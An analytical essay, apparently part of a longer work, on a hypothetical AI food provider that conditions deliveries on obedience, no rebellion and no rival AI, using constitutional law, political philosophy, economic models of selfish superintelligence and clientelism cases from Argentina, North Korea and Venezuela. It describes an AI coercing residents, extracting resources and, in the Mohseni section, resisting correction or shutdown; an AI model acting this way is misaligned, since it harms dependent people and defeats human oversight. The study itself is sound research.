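In *Allocational Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Seth Kreimer proposed that judges distinguish threats from offers by using a baseline drawn from history, equality or prediction. The historical baseline is what the person received before the government imposed the condition. The equality baseline is what the government gives to similar people who do not exercise the right. The predictive baseline is what the government would do if it were not allowed to impose the condition.

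The notice is a threat when judged by history, as it was on Nozick's account, and also when judged by equality, because obedient neighbours still receive the food. The result is less certain when judged by prediction. A provider that could not demand obedience might keep feeding everyone because food costs it so little, or it might stop the vans altogether. If it would keep feeding everyone, the condition is purely a means of control.

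Sullivan thinks coercion is the wrong test. When the law neither requires a benefit nor protects people's reliance on it, she argues, there is no expected course of events against which to judge whether a condition is coercive. She also considers the test too narrow, because the American constitution protects speech from milder discouragement as well as from compulsion. A condition can therefore do unacceptable damage even if people can refuse it.

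Sullivan is equally doubtful about germaneness, a close connection between a condition and the purpose of the benefit. In her example, a California couple needed a permit to rebuild their beach house, and the state demanded in return that they let the public walk across their land. The Supreme Court objected, but suggested that the state could have demanded a public viewing spot on the same land, because the new house would have blocked the view. Strangers would have occupied the property under either condition. Sullivan adds that unrelated conditions may be ordinary political bargaining, and that related ones can still be oppressive.

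American courts are rarely strict about requiring a spending condition to be related to its programme. The highway money and the drinking age were related closely enough because both concerned road safety. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never struck down a spending condition for being unrelated.

Sullivan would instead ask how a condition redistributes power. Constitutional rights keep some private choices out of the government's control, so a condition is dangerous if it moves many people's choices in the direction the government prefers. Rights also require the government to treat people evenly however they use those rights. A tax break for opposition members who switch parties would violate this even if everyone found it easy to refuse. Finally, conditions can create a lower class of citizen. If a government pays for a poor mother's food only if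 she agrees to sterilisation, she has to give up a right that richer women keep.

Sullivan thinks the first of these dangers grows as the government displaces private suppliers of a benefit, because the government gains more power to crowd out dissent. This approach fits the town better than looking for a baseline. A court could ask how many residents now get their food from the provider, what the conditions make them stop doing, and who gains from that. It wouldn't have to decide whether drought or the provider had ended the old livelihoods.

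Richard Epstein, a law professor much more sympathetic to free markets, also worries about monopoly. In *Unconstitutional Conditions, State Power, and the Limits of Consent* (1988), he asks why consent should not settle the matter, as it usually does in a private deal. Part of his answer is that a state often controls something people cannot buy elsewhere, such as the public roads. A haulier who dislikes the state's terms has no other road network to use. Epstein also thinks that people may individually accept terms they would have refused if they could have acted together.

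Both problems exist in the town. Suppose the provider could not withstand the consequences of cutting off more than 500 households at once. If every household refused the new terms, the provider would probably have to back down. But each household that expects the others to give in has a strong reason to sign first, so all of them may sign even though nearly all would rather have refused. Their signatures would then be weak evidence that the terms were acceptable.

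### Conditions that officials write themselves

Most of these rulings concern conditions that a legislature enacted, but since 2025 many of the disputed conditions in the United States have come from the president and his officials. The Trump administration threatened law firms with the loss of security clearances and government contracts. It also terminated $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard, which sued, arguing that the government was trying to control its speech. A federal agency may impose a funding condition only if Congress has given it the authority, as the Congressional Research Service explains, so a court can sometimes strike down a condition without deciding whether it violates anyone's rights.

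Legal scholars argued in 2026 that conditions of this kind need their own rules because an official can put a threat in a private letter, aim it at one recipient and withdraw it before a judge sees it, whereas a statute is public and needs a majority. One proposal is for courts to be more suspicious when the condition comes from someone who does not normally run the programme, or when it endangers money from several unrelated programmes at once. Rules that are too strict could deny officials the freedom they need to adjust terms informally, and officials who fear a lawsuit over every letter may put less in writing.

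The town's provider resembles an official more than a legislature. It wrote its terms alone, and it can change them next week or apply them to only one street. Its notice also covers food, water and medicine together, so someone could lose their insulin over a dispute about a meeting in the town hall.

### Germany: a duty must lead out of need

German law avoids Sullivan's problem of the missing baseline because the constitution guarantees a minimum. The Federal Constitutional Court derives a right to the means for a dignified existence from human dignity together with the principle of the social state. Everyone has this right, and people do not lose it by behaving badly.

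The court's ruling of 5 November 2019 arose from a dispute between a job centre and an unemployed man. The centre offered him warehouse work, the trade he had trained for, and he refused because he wanted to work in sales. The centre cut his benefit by 30%, or €117.30 a month, and doubled the cut when he then failed to take up a work trial. Under the law, a further breach led to a complete loss of support, and every sanction lasted three months, even if the claimant began to cooperate the next day.

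The judges accepted that the state may expect people to help themselves and may enforce that duty. But they set strict limits, because a sanction takes away part of what the state itself must guarantee:

1. The duty must help the person overcome their need, mainly by getting work. The state may not use it to improve people's character, or use the sanction simply to punish them.
2. The duty and the sanction must be proportionate. They must be suitable for their purpose, go no further than necessary and not ask too much of the person.
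3. The person must be able to avoid the sanction by their own conduct, and to regain full support within a reasonable time by cooperating.
4. Officials must be able to make exceptions in cases of hardship.

A 30% cut could meet these tests if the law dropped the rigid three-month period and allowed exceptions for hardship. The 60% cut failed because there was too little evidence that it worked to justify such a severe burden, and the complete withdrawal of support failed for similar reasons. The judges also thought that the longer such a law had been in force, the less the government could rely on plausible guesses about its effects.

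They left one narrow exception. The state may withdraw all support while a person deliberately refuses a real, reasonable job that would pay enough to live on, provided the person has no good reason and has had a chance to explain. The exception assumes that such a person can meet their own needs immediately, so a vague belief that they could find work is not enough.

Stricter rules took effect on 1 July 2026. The government's draft, which Artmann and colleagues assessed before it became law, set a three-month cut of 30% for breaches such as failing to apply for jobs. People who refused a specific job or missed three appointments in a row could lose their whole standard benefit, with rent still going to the landlord. Those who continued to miss appointments could eventually lose the rent as well.

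The government could defend the rule on refused jobs by pointing to the exception in the 2019 ruling. For missed appointments, it argued that a job centre cannot support someone it can't reach, because it can't establish whether that person still needs help. Bärbel Bas, the labour minister, said the sanctions went to the limit of what the constitution allowed. Critics replied that missing an appointment differs from turning down a wage. A person with severe depression may miss three appointments and have no job to go to, so the cut leaves them with nothing to live on. The government's case therefore seems much stronger for refused jobs than for missed appointments, where much depends on whether officials identify ill people before cutting the benefit.

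The town's provider does badly under the German tests. There are hardly any jobs, so obeying the provider does not lead residents out of need, and the exception for refusing work would almost never apply. The ban on rival AI even reverses the purpose of the German duty, since a resident who built a system to grow her own food would be doing what a job centre wants claimants to do.

Copying the 30% figure would be a mistake, though. The German cut applied to a cash allowance that covered clothing and phone bills as well as food, while housing and health insurance continued, so claimants could decide what to give up. When a provider supplies goods directly, residents don't have that choice. A 30% cut in food falls entirely on food, and a 30% cut in heart medicine could kill the person taking it.

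### Food as an instrument of pressure

Most countries have ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a treaty that includes rights to food and social security. The United States has signed it but not ratified it. A UN committee of experts interprets the treaty in documents called general comments, which are influential but do not bind states as the treaty does.

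*General Comment 12* (1999), on the right to food, includes the sentence most obviously relevant to the town: "Food should never be used as an instrument of political and economic pressure." The committee was writing mainly about embargoes between states, so the sentence doesn't directly govern a supplier and its customers. But other parts of the comment apply within a country, where a state must not take away people's existing access to food and must ensure that companies and individuals do not deprive people of it. A government that let a company starve disobedient households could therefore be violating the treaty, even though the company had not signed it.

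*General Comment 19* (2008), on social security, requires conditions on benefits to be reasonable, proportionate and transparent. A state that reduces or stops a benefit needs reasonable grounds set out in national law, and must follow a fair procedure with notice and a way to appeal. The committee adds that nobody should lose the minimum essential level of benefits under any circumstances, which includes food, water, basic shelter and essential health care. This is stricter than the German court's position, which allows a total cut for someone who refuses a real job.

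### A checklist for the town

The three bodies of law have different starting points, but they can be combined into a set of questions about any conduct condition, which the table applies to the notice. An American court would not insist on every question, and a German court would give far more weight to the third and fifth.

| Question | "Obey our instructions" | "Do not rebel" | "Do not build rival AI" |
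|---|---|---|---|
| Can people tell in advance what it requires? | No, the next instruction could be anything | Yes if it means violence, no if it means disloyalty | Only if the provider defines "rival" |
| Could a government demand this directly? | Not where it touches speech, worship or meetings | Yes for violence, no for criticism | Perhaps, if the system were dangerous |
| Does it help people out of need, or serve the purpose of the deliveries? | Rarely | A ban on attacking vans protects the supply | No, it closes off another source of food |
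| Can people comply, and does full support then return? | Only until the next instruction | The notice does not say | The notice does not say |
| Does the sanction leave people with the essentials? | No | No | No |
| Must the provider prove a breach at a fair hearing first? | No | No | No |

The obedience term does worst, and narrowing it would not help much, because it is useful to the provider only because it is open-ended. The other two terms could be rewritten. For example, a rule that anyone who damaged a van would lose luxury goods for a month, after a hearing and with food and medicine unaffected, could pass every row. The notice would fail the fifth row even if all its terms were sensible, because it stops all provision for any breach. Whether anyone could safely forbid rival systems depends partly on the dangers of AI, which these legal tests do not cover.

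They also apply fully only if the provider is a state. The US Constitution does not usually restrain private companies. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), holding that a company that owned an entire town could not have a Jehovah's Witness prosecuted for handing out literature on its pavement. Later judges have read that decision narrowly. Residents of a company-run town might do better with ordinary legislation modelled on the old duty of ferries and railways to serve everyone on reasonable terms. An autonomous AI system might not be a legal person, in which case a court would have nobody to give an order to.

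A court must also be independent of the party it is judging. The American constitution forbids Congress from cutting a federal judge's pay, and Alexander Hamilton gave the reason in *Federalist* No. 79 (1788): "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". The town's judges received the same notice as everyone else. They could not rule freely on whether the notice was lawful unless they had a food supply that the provider could not stop.

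## When does protection become a racket?

Every state expects people to obey it in return for protection. The town's provider could defend its notice in the same way, by saying that it keeps residents from going hungry and they do as it asks in return. But a gangster who collects money from shopkeepers also claims to sell protection. The defence works only if the state has some feature that the gangster lacks, and the provider has that feature too.

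In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly distinguishes racketeers from legitimate protectors by where the danger comes from. A racketeer "produces both the danger and, at a price, the shield against it". Someone who supplies a needed shield but has little control over whether the danger appears is a legitimate protector, especially if he charges no more than his competitors.

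Tilly thought many governments were closer to the racketeer. Some invented or provoked threats of war, then taxed people to meet them. A government's efforts to raise money and keep order were often the largest threat to its citizens' livelihoods. He drew this analogy from a few centuries of European history and admitted that the essay contained hardly any evidence.

It isn't always obvious who produced a danger. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 100 signatories of an open letter warning that hospitals and companies could soon be at risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*, 2026). Firms like these build the kind of AI that makes such attacks easier, and they could also sell AI that defends against them. That doesn't make the warning a racket, because many other developers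 add to the danger and no single firm could end it by stopping work.

The danger in the town is hunger, which the provider helped cause if it displaced the farms. If drought ruined the farms instead, the provider looks like a legitimate protector, at least until it bans rival AI and so gains control over whether hunger returns. A provider can therefore rescue the town from hunger it did not cause and still become a racketeer.

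### Protection in return for obedience

The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, would probably have told the residents to accept. He thought that people without a ruler live in a perpetual war of everyone against their neighbours, and that they submit to a sovereign to escape it. "The end of obedience is protection," he wrote, using "end" to mean purpose. He thought a choice made out of fear could still be free, as when a man willingly throws his goods into the sea to stop his ship from sinking. He also thought that someone whose "means of life" are in an enemy's hands, as the residents' are in the provider's, may accept life and liberty on condition of obedience, and then has a duty to keep the bargain.

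Hobbes also discouraged people from asking how a ruler had come to power. In *A Review, and Conclusion*, the last chapter of *Leviathan*, he wrote that there is hardly a state whose beginnings "can in conscience be justified". He warned that rulers who defend the wars that brought them to power also give every successful rebel a justification. Having just lived through a civil war, he understandably preferred a settled bad ruler to a new argument about who deserved to rule. But people cannot tell a protector from a racketeer without asking where the danger came from.

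Even so, Hobbes's bargain has limits that would help the residents. The duty to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect people, so a household whose deliveries have stopped would no longer owe the provider anything, including compliance with the ban on rival AI, and could look for food anywhere. Hobbes also held that a subject may disobey an order to go without food or medicine, and that a person the victor keeps in prison or in chains has no duty to submit.

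Under these limits, though, a family would gain its freedom only after it had lost its food. Until then, Hobbes set no upper limit on what the sovereign could demand in return for protection. He allowed subjects to sue the sovereign over what an existing law required, but not over what the sovereign took by power.

Hobbes's argument also fits a sovereign better than a food supplier. A ruler cannot keep the peace if everyone ignores the law, so obedience is part of how the protection works. The town's machines would grow just as much food if residents ignored every instruction except the one about leaving the vans alone. So even if Hobbes was right about states, his reasoning supports only the rules that the deliveries depend on.

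### The bandit who settles down

The economist Mancur Olson (1993) explained in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* why a ruler might protect people without any bargain. He had read about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily and used his army to suppress bandits, including a large roving band led by a man known as White Wolf. Most people in the territory seemed to prefer Feng to the roving bandits, and Olson wondered why they would rather have a thief who stayed than one who soon left.

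Olson argued that a bandit who stays in one place has a reason not to take everything. Suppose a district would produce 100 a year without tax, and produces one less for every percentage point of tax. A 50% tax reduces output to 50 and collects 25. An 80% tax reduces output to 20 and collects only 16. A ruler who takes everything gets nothing the following year, because nobody produces anything. So the settled bandit taxes at the rate that brings in the most. He also stops other people from robbing or killing his taxpayers, and pays for roads or courts if these raise output enough to bring in more tax than they cost. Olson called this stake in the district's output an "encompassing interest" and compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

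Olson didn't claim that subjects do well in the end under a ruler who protects them, any more than cattle do under a rancher. The ruler still takes as much as he can. If he expects to lose power next year, he gains by seizing anything worth more than the tax it would yield before then, so he becomes a roving bandit again. He can promise not to, but by definition no judge can overrule an autocrat, so people never have good reason to trust him completely.

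Olson's bandit protects his subjects because they produce what he takes, and the town's residents produce almost nothing.

### Four questions about a protector

Tilly was mainly interested in the source of the danger, Hobbes in whether the protection was real, and Olson in the protector's motive. Between them they suggest four questions that someone could put to any protector:

1. Who made the danger, or controls whether it comes?
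2. Who sets the price?
3. Can the payer leave?
4. Can the protector change the terms against the payer's will?

Keeping these separate helps because a respectable protector may do badly on one of them. Most households can't choose another water company, but few people would call the company a racket, because it didn't create the need for water and a regulator usually limits what it charges.

Tilly borrows a calculation about the price of protection from the economic historian Frederic Lane. If a prince can keep order and hold off enemies for 50 million pounds but collects 75 million in tax, the other 25 million is "tribute", a profit from controlling force. The size of the tribute depends on who owns the government. Citizens who owned it would keep both the costs and the tribute low. A self-interested monarch would maximize the tribute. Managers who owned it would do the same and also pay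 themselves well, which would raise the costs.

A provider that the residents owned jointly would resemble the first of these governments. An AI system acting for itself would be more like the managers, and might count a great deal of extra computing power as a cost of running the town. Either way, Lane's subtraction can't be applied to the notice, because the provider demands obedience from residents, not money. An outsider could still compare the notice with what a competing supplier would ask for the same deliveries, if such a supplier existed.

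Lane treated taxpayers as customers. When critics objected that nobody had asked taxpayers whether they wanted to buy protection, he answered that they could refuse to pay and take the consequences. Tilly thought this dismissed the objection. An AI provider could make Lane's argument too, since households could decline its terms, even if they would then starve. People are free to leave only if they can get the same necessities elsewhere or produce them.

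The fourth question is partly about power. Tilly found that when ordinary people resisted strongly, European rulers conceded guarantees of rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies, which then limited what the rulers could do next. Olson similarly thought democracy was most likely to emerge where no leader was strong enough to defeat all the others. Neither outcome depended on the ruler's goodwill. But these rulers needed taxes and soldiers from the people resisting them, and an automated provider might need neither.

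### A selfish AI with something to lose

Economists have started to apply Olson's reasoning to AI. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) imagines an AI far more capable than any human that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which humans own, and can either buy it or steal it. Thompson argues that even this AI would often hold back. The numbers below are invented to illustrate Thompson's reasoning.

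In the first case, humans can still punish the AI. Suppose stealing is worth 10 to it and buying is worth 6, while being caught and punished would cost it 5. Humans lose 8 if they let a theft go, but only 3 if they take the zinc back and punish the AI, so they would punish it. The AI expects this and buys the zinc. If punishing the AI cost humans 9 instead, they would let the theft go and the AI would steal. The law therefore restrains a selfish AI only while enforcing it costs humans less than the theft would.

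Suppose next that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it steals everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less. Stealing is then worth 10 this year and only 2 in every later year, whereas taking a moderate cut, which Thompson calls skimming, is worth 6 every year. Write δ for the AI's patience, meaning how much it values a unit next year compared with a unit now. It skims if

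δ × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 6

An AI that steals everything gains at once but takes a loss every year afterward, and it discounts those losses because they come later. The discounted losses are at least as large as the gain if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. Competition therefore protects people only from an AI that cares enough about the future.

A long horizon can keep an AI from robbing people even when it has no rivals. If people cannot leave, robbing them still reduces what the AI can take later, because people who have lost everything produce little. The same inequality applies, so a patient AI taxes people instead of ruining them. Thompson expects AI to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Such an AI might even enslave people and still give them food, health care and education, if these increased what it could take from them. That would be a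 kind of floor, but it would reach only people whose work repaid its cost.

Thompson also considers an AI that deals with people only once. People can produce just enough to live on, leaving it little to steal, so it may pay them in advance to produce more. The idea comes from research on how people traded with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. On this account, an AI would take everything only if people could neither punish it nor leave, and it cared little about the future.

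This usefully corrects the assumption that a powerful selfish AI must be violent. But all of Thompson's protections after the first case depend on people producing something the AI wants to keep taking. People in the town produce very little. If they still own something valuable, such as land, the AI's patience may not protect them, because the land is just as useful once they have gone. In the inequality, the 2 becomes a 10 and the left side falls to zero, so the AI steals however patient it is.

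Thompson briefly discusses an AI that needs no human inputs, and argues that it would have little reason to steal. It might still harm people through something like pollution, and they could pay it to stop. But the town's residents would have trouble finding anything to pay with.

### What bargaining guarantees

Olson's rancher looks after his cattle because he profits from them. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work, as Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, points out. The paper examines the hope that humans and AI will go on needing each other, so that the relationship stays good for both. It uses a model in which the two sides divide a fixed stock of resources, and four ideas do most of the work:

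- Alignment is the weight the AI gives to human welfare compared with its own goal, from 0 (none) to 1 (it cares about nothing else).
- Dependence is the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without human cooperation. An AI that is 95% independent would lose 5%.
- The pre-AI baseline is how well off humans were before AI, when they had all the resources but used them less productively.
- The disagreement point is what each side gets if bargaining fails.

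People easily confuse the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails, with what humans had before AI. A bargain guarantees each side only its disagreement point, because that is all it can fall back on. If failed bargaining would leave humans worse off than they were before AI, they may accept terms that also leave them worse off than before.

Suppose an AI doesn't care about humans at all and is 95% independent, meaning that it can produce alone 95% of what it could produce with human help. It will give up at most 5% of the resources to get that help, since giving up more would leave it with less than it could make alone. Mohseni proves that, in general, exchange can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if the AI's dependence (5% in this example) is greater than both the share humans need to match their pre-AI baseline and the share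 needed to keep human labour and institutions going. The AI's capability doesn't affect this condition, because greater capability raises what it makes alone and what it makes with help in the same proportion.

Mohseni measures human welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the human share of resources and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans held all resources (x = 1) at ordinary productivity (s = 1), which gives 1 − e^(−1), or 0.632. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive (s = 10). Humans then need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before. Suppose also that if bargaining failed, humans would lose half their pre-AI welfare and the AI would lose only the cooperation, and that keeping human labour going takes less than 5% of resources.

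| Situation | Human share of resources (s = 10) | Human welfare |
|---|---|---|
| As well off as before AI | 10% | 0.632 |
| Most that the uncaring AI will concede | 5% | 0.393 |
| No better than having no deal | 3.8% | 0.316 |

A deal that gives humans 4.5% of the resources leaves them with a welfare of 0.362. Both sides prefer this to no deal, since the AI keeps 95.5% of the resources and would produce only 95% of the maximum alone. Yet humans have lost over 40% of the welfare they had before AI, even though nobody has fought.

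Humans accept this only because walking away has become so much worse. If failed bargaining did them no harm, they would refuse anything under 10%. The AI would offer no more than 5%, so there would be no deal and they would live as before. Mohseni takes the harm from failed bargaining as given, and notes that it needn't come from war, since an AI could outbid people for land and energy. That raises Tilly's question of who made the danger. If the AI bought up the farmland and then offered the 4.5%, it would be running a racket, even if every step was peaceful, because it would have caused the hunger it was selling relief from.

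### How much depends on the numbers?

The result depends on how much more productive AI makes people's resources. In this version of the model, if resources become s times as productive, humans need a share of 1/s to match their old welfare. At a hundred times the productivity, humans would need only 1%, so the 5% that the AI was willing to concede would leave them far better off. Growth can therefore keep the exchange worthwhile for people for a long time. Mohseni replies that people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts they need only up to a point. Once the AI is completely independent, growth alone gives it no reason to leave people anything.

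A large range of acceptable deals doesn't guarantee a good one, either. An AI that was only 80% independent would be willing to concede up to 20%, twice what humans need when s = 10. But if it had nearly all the bargaining power, it would give humans only enough to keep them working or to leave them no worse off than without a deal. If that amount is 5%, welfare is again 0.393.

Thompson's remedy, competition, helps less than it seems to. Mohseni shows that when rival AIs bid for human cooperation, the human share rises to the full value of that cooperation but no further, which is still only 5% if the AIs are 95% independent of it. A second provider in the town might offer gentler terms, but it would have no more use for the residents' work than the first.

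If the machines still need fifty technicians, those fifty could do better than other residents because they can withhold their work. But Mohseni also proves that identical groups who can each supply what the AI needs will undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement point. Thousands of able adults could perhaps train for the fifty jobs, and that competition could remove the technicians' advantage. A technicians' union that controlled entry would keep its leverage, but the other residents would have to hope that the union looked after them.

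When people have no leverage left, their welfare depends on the AI's alignment. Mohseni calculates the minimum alignment a fully independent AI would need to leave people as well off as before. If humans need 10% of resources and the AI can turn all resources into 100 units of its own goal, the required alignment is at least 0.94. At 1,000 units, it is at least 0.99. These figures depend on how one measures the two sides' welfare, and they approach 1 only if the AI's goal can absorb more and more resources. Mohseni acknowledges that this assumption could be false. An AI with a modest goal might leave people the 10% they need without caring about them nearly as much.

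### Would an AI that needs nothing want obedience?

Both models are about who gets how much, and neither includes a provider that sets conditions for keeping a share. In both models, therefore, a resident who eats well but must keep quiet is as well off as one who eats well and can say what she likes.

One way to add conduct to the model is to treat each condition as a loss to the people who have to meet it. At a share of 4.5%, humans are 0.046 better off than with no deal, so they would accept conditions that set them back by up to that much. At 10% they are 0.316 better off and would accept losses nearly seven times as large. A generous provider can therefore demand more obedience than a mean one before people prefer to walk away, so the quality of its food doesn't prove that its terms are fair.

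But an AI might have no reason to want obedience. Employers give orders because they need things done, and the town's machines already do nearly everything. Watching ten thousand people takes some effort, and an AI that needed nothing from them might find it simpler to feed them and leave them alone. Mohseni discusses a related argument by Matthew Barnett that an AI which no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this argument for humans who care only about consumption.

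A provider may still want to remove threats, and Mohseni's model allows for this in part, because humans have leverage if they can make the AI worse off when bargaining fails. Suppose a rebellion could make a fully independent AI lose 6% of its output. The AI would rather concede a share of just under 6% than face one. If a rule against rebellion reliably removed the danger, the AI would no longer have to make that concession, and it would be better off providing a conditional floor that used 1% of its resources. Mohseni's model has no such rule, but adding one gives even a self-sufficient AI a motive for the second term of the notice.

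A provider that only wanted to be safe might do better to feed everyone without conditions, because people who are well fed and free to complain have less reason to rebel than people who have just watched a neighbour's deliveries stop. That might not hold if the provider was confident that it could detect and defeat any resistance.

The threat from residents also shrinks as the AI's output grows. If output rises tenfold and residents can do no more damage than before, a loss of 6% becomes 0.6%, and a conditional floor that takes up 1% of output is no longer worth having just to prevent that damage. The temptation to demand good behaviour may therefore be greatest at an intermediate stage, when the AI no longer needs people's work but angry residents can still do it serious damage. Rival AI is the exception, because residents with a capable system of their own could do damage that kept pace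 with the provider's growth. Even an extremely powerful provider would then have a selfish reason to forbid such a system, whether or not it also had a good one.

The result of Mohseni's that comes closest to modelling conduct concerns correction. Suppose people value being able to correct the AI as well as consumption, and no amount of consumption would make up for losing all control. Even a modest goal gives an AI a reason to resist correction, which might stop it from reaching that goal. If people put 40% of the weight on control and the AI is fully achieving its goal, its alignment must be at least 0.2 for it to accept a 10% chance of correction, and at least 0.6 for it to accept a 60% chance. The more effective the oversight, the more the AI has to care about people to accept it. In the town, an uncaring AI provider might not mind what residents said about the food, but would mind a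 great deal if they tried to change its instructions or switch it off.

A demand for general obedience is harder to explain as self-defence. An AI might issue pointless instructions to find out who resists, but a system that already monitored the town would hardly need to. The demand makes more sense if people control the provider. Mohseni notes that when AI remains a tool, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it, and that party's alignment is in effect how much it cares about everyone else. The people in control may need others' labour as little as the machines do, but still want votes, flattery or the silence of an old opponent.

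## How have rulers used food and income as leverage?

Governments, political parties and employers have often used food and income to get votes, work or silence from people who needed support. Support seems to give them leverage when they can see how people behave, can cut off individuals at will, and face no competing supplier. None of the cases that follow involved an AI provider, but the town's provider would have all three advantages.

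### Ten bags of food for forty voters

When a party hands out food before a secret ballot, people can take the food and still vote as they like. *Perverse Accountability* (Stokes, 2005) explains how Argentina's Peronist party got round this problem. One party worker had to bring about 40 neighbours to the polls, and the party gave her ten bags of food to do it. Workers like her had often known the voters for years. Argentine parties also printed their own ballot papers, so a worker could hand someone the party's ballot in the taxi to the polling station, leaving little chance to swap it.

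Stokes uses the term "perverse accountability" for parties finding out how people vote and punishing them for it. This reverses democratic accountability, in which voters are supposed to watch what parties do and punish the bad ones. In a 2003 survey of 2,000 Argentines, 37% believed that party workers could find out how a neighbour had voted, although the ballot was officially secret.

Stokes models the bargain as a game that repeats at every election. If the party catches someone who took the food and voted for its opponent, it never gives that person anything again. One organiser described how she treated such a voter: "He's dead. He died, forever." In simplified notation, a voter goes along with the party if

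c ≤ b × pβ / (1 − β + pβ)

Here b is the value of the food to the voter, c is how much they dislike voting for the party, p is the chance that the party detects a broken promise, and β is how much they value the next election's food compared with this one's. Suppose b is 10 and β is 0.9. If votes are perfectly secret, p is zero and the food changes no one's vote. If the party catches one defector in ten, it can win over anyone whose dislike is below about 4.7. Perfect surveillance would raise that limit only to 9, so the party gets more than half of that influence by catching only one defector in ten.

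The model also predicts that the bags will go to people who mildly prefer the other side, since loyal supporters would vote for the party anyway and committed opponents would refuse the bargain. It predicts that they will go to poor people too, who value the food most. In a survey of 1,920 Argentine voters after the 2001 election, 12% of those on low incomes said a party had given them something, usually food. Stokes estimated that a person at the bottom on income, education and housing had a 13% chance of receiving goods and admitting that the goods influenced their vote, compared with 0.2% for a person at the top. People in small towns were also more likely to receive goods, probably because party workers there could find out more about them.

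### Removing the alternatives

Most of Stokes's voters could get food elsewhere, but authoritarian governments can make that harder. *Coercive Distribution* (Albertus, Fenner and Slater, 2018) argues that such governments hand out benefits to consolidate their monopoly on power, and that thinking of this as a trade of gifts for support misses the coercion. The benefits undercut rival elites and leave ordinary people in lasting "coercive dependence" on the state.

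Peru's military governments of 1968 to 1980 broke the power of the country's landed elite. They expropriated about 15,000 properties, or 45% of all farmland, according to Albertus's study *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy*. Many peasants gained, and the reform ended the remaining servitude in the countryside. But much of the land went to cooperatives supervised by the state, so people who had depended on a landlord now depended on officials.

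North Korea's government banned private trade in grain in 1957 and fed city dwellers through a public distribution system. Official daily rations depended on age and occupation: about 900 grams of grain for a heavy labourer, 700 for an ordinary worker and 300 for a pensioner. Workers got their ration coupons through their workplace and lost food for days they missed. Anyone who left an assigned job therefore risked going hungry, because they could not legally buy grain elsewhere.

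This leverage lasted only as long as the state had food to give. Soviet aid ended, floods ruined harvests, and in the mid-1990s rations stopped in much of the country. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland estimate that the famine killed between 600,000 and one million people. Many survivors lived by trading illegally or farming hillsides, and the state lost much of its control over where they worked. In 2005 it banned private grain sales again and tried to restore rationing, but the ban failed because the state could not supply enough food. A competent AI provider would be much less likely to lose its leverage by running out of supplies.

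### Venezuela's list

Researchers have unusually good measurements from Venezuela because they obtained the list of opponents that the government had circulated. From late 2002 to the end of 2003, more than 4.7 million Venezuelans signed at least one of three petitions for a vote to remove President Hugo Chávez. A pro-government legislator published the signers' names on a website. A warning on a billboard in Caracas read, "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not."

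After Chávez won the recall vote in August 2004, a computer program called Maisanta spread through the public sector. An official could type in someone's identity card number and see whether that person had signed the third petition and whether they took part in several of the government's social programmes.

*The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2011) matched the list to a national household survey. After the list's release, signers' earnings fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points, relative to non-signers. The 2009 working paper by Hsieh and colleagues gives good reasons to think that the list caused these losses. The gap between the two groups had been steady until 2004. People who signed the third petition lost about 9% of their earnings, while people who signed only the earlier ones, whom Maisanta did not identify, had no measurable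 loss. Non-signers who were as educated as the signers, or who did the same kinds of job, also had no clear fall in earnings.

### Venezuela's food boxes

In 2016, the government of Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, set up local committees, known as CLAP, to sell subsidised boxes of food. The economist Francisco Rodríguez reports in *How Clientelism Works* (2024) that the scheme came to reach about 90% of households, although many got their boxes irregularly. Pro-government organisations chose most of the committee members. Each street organiser typically served no more than 15 families and could easily learn which of them had gone to an opposition rally. Poor families had few alternatives because, as VOA reported in 2018, the country's food production had fallen sharply and currency controls restricted private imports.

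Venezuela's government introduced an electronic "fatherland card" and increasingly linked it to food, health care and other benefits. A Reuters investigation reprinted by the Taipei Times (2018) reported that the government hired the Chinese company ZTE in 2017 to build the card's database as part of a $70 million security effort. The database stored people's income, medical history, benefits and party membership, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Reuters Confirms the Carnet de la Patria Is Utterly Evil* (2018).

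In Venezuela's regional elections of October 2017, officials put booths next to polling stations where people could renew their cards. Penfold (2018), in *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections*, reports that some voters had to leave their card at the booth while they voted. By late afternoon, booth staff could see which people had not renewed their cards, and contacted them. The card did not record anyone's vote, but a hungry person might not have wanted to rely on that. The governing party won 18 of 23 states during an economic collapse. Penfold thinks the card and the booths explain much of the result but also considers electoral fraud, so the number of votes gained through food is unknown.

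Some popular evidence of favouritism is weaker than it looks. CSIS's *The Maduro Diet* reports that 83% of pro-Maduro voters, but only 14% of independents, called government food boxes their main source of food. Rodríguez explains how this kind of gap can arise without any targeting. Suppose a government offers food to 100 supporters and 100 opponents in return for a promise of support. All the supporters accept, because they already back the government, but only 40 opponents do. Supporters then make up 71% of the recipients, even though everyone had the same offer. The offer is still conditional, but the gap doesn't show that officials gave supporters priority.

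An unexpected election allowed a better test. In November 2021 the Supreme Court stopped the count for governor in Barinas state, where the opposition was ahead, and ordered a new vote for January. Rodríguez found that the repeat election made people in Barinas more likely to receive food boxes than people in neighbouring Apure. Moderate opponents and third-party voters gained most, much as Stokes's model predicts. But people can take food from a government and still vote against it if the ballot is secret enough, and the opposition won by 14 points.

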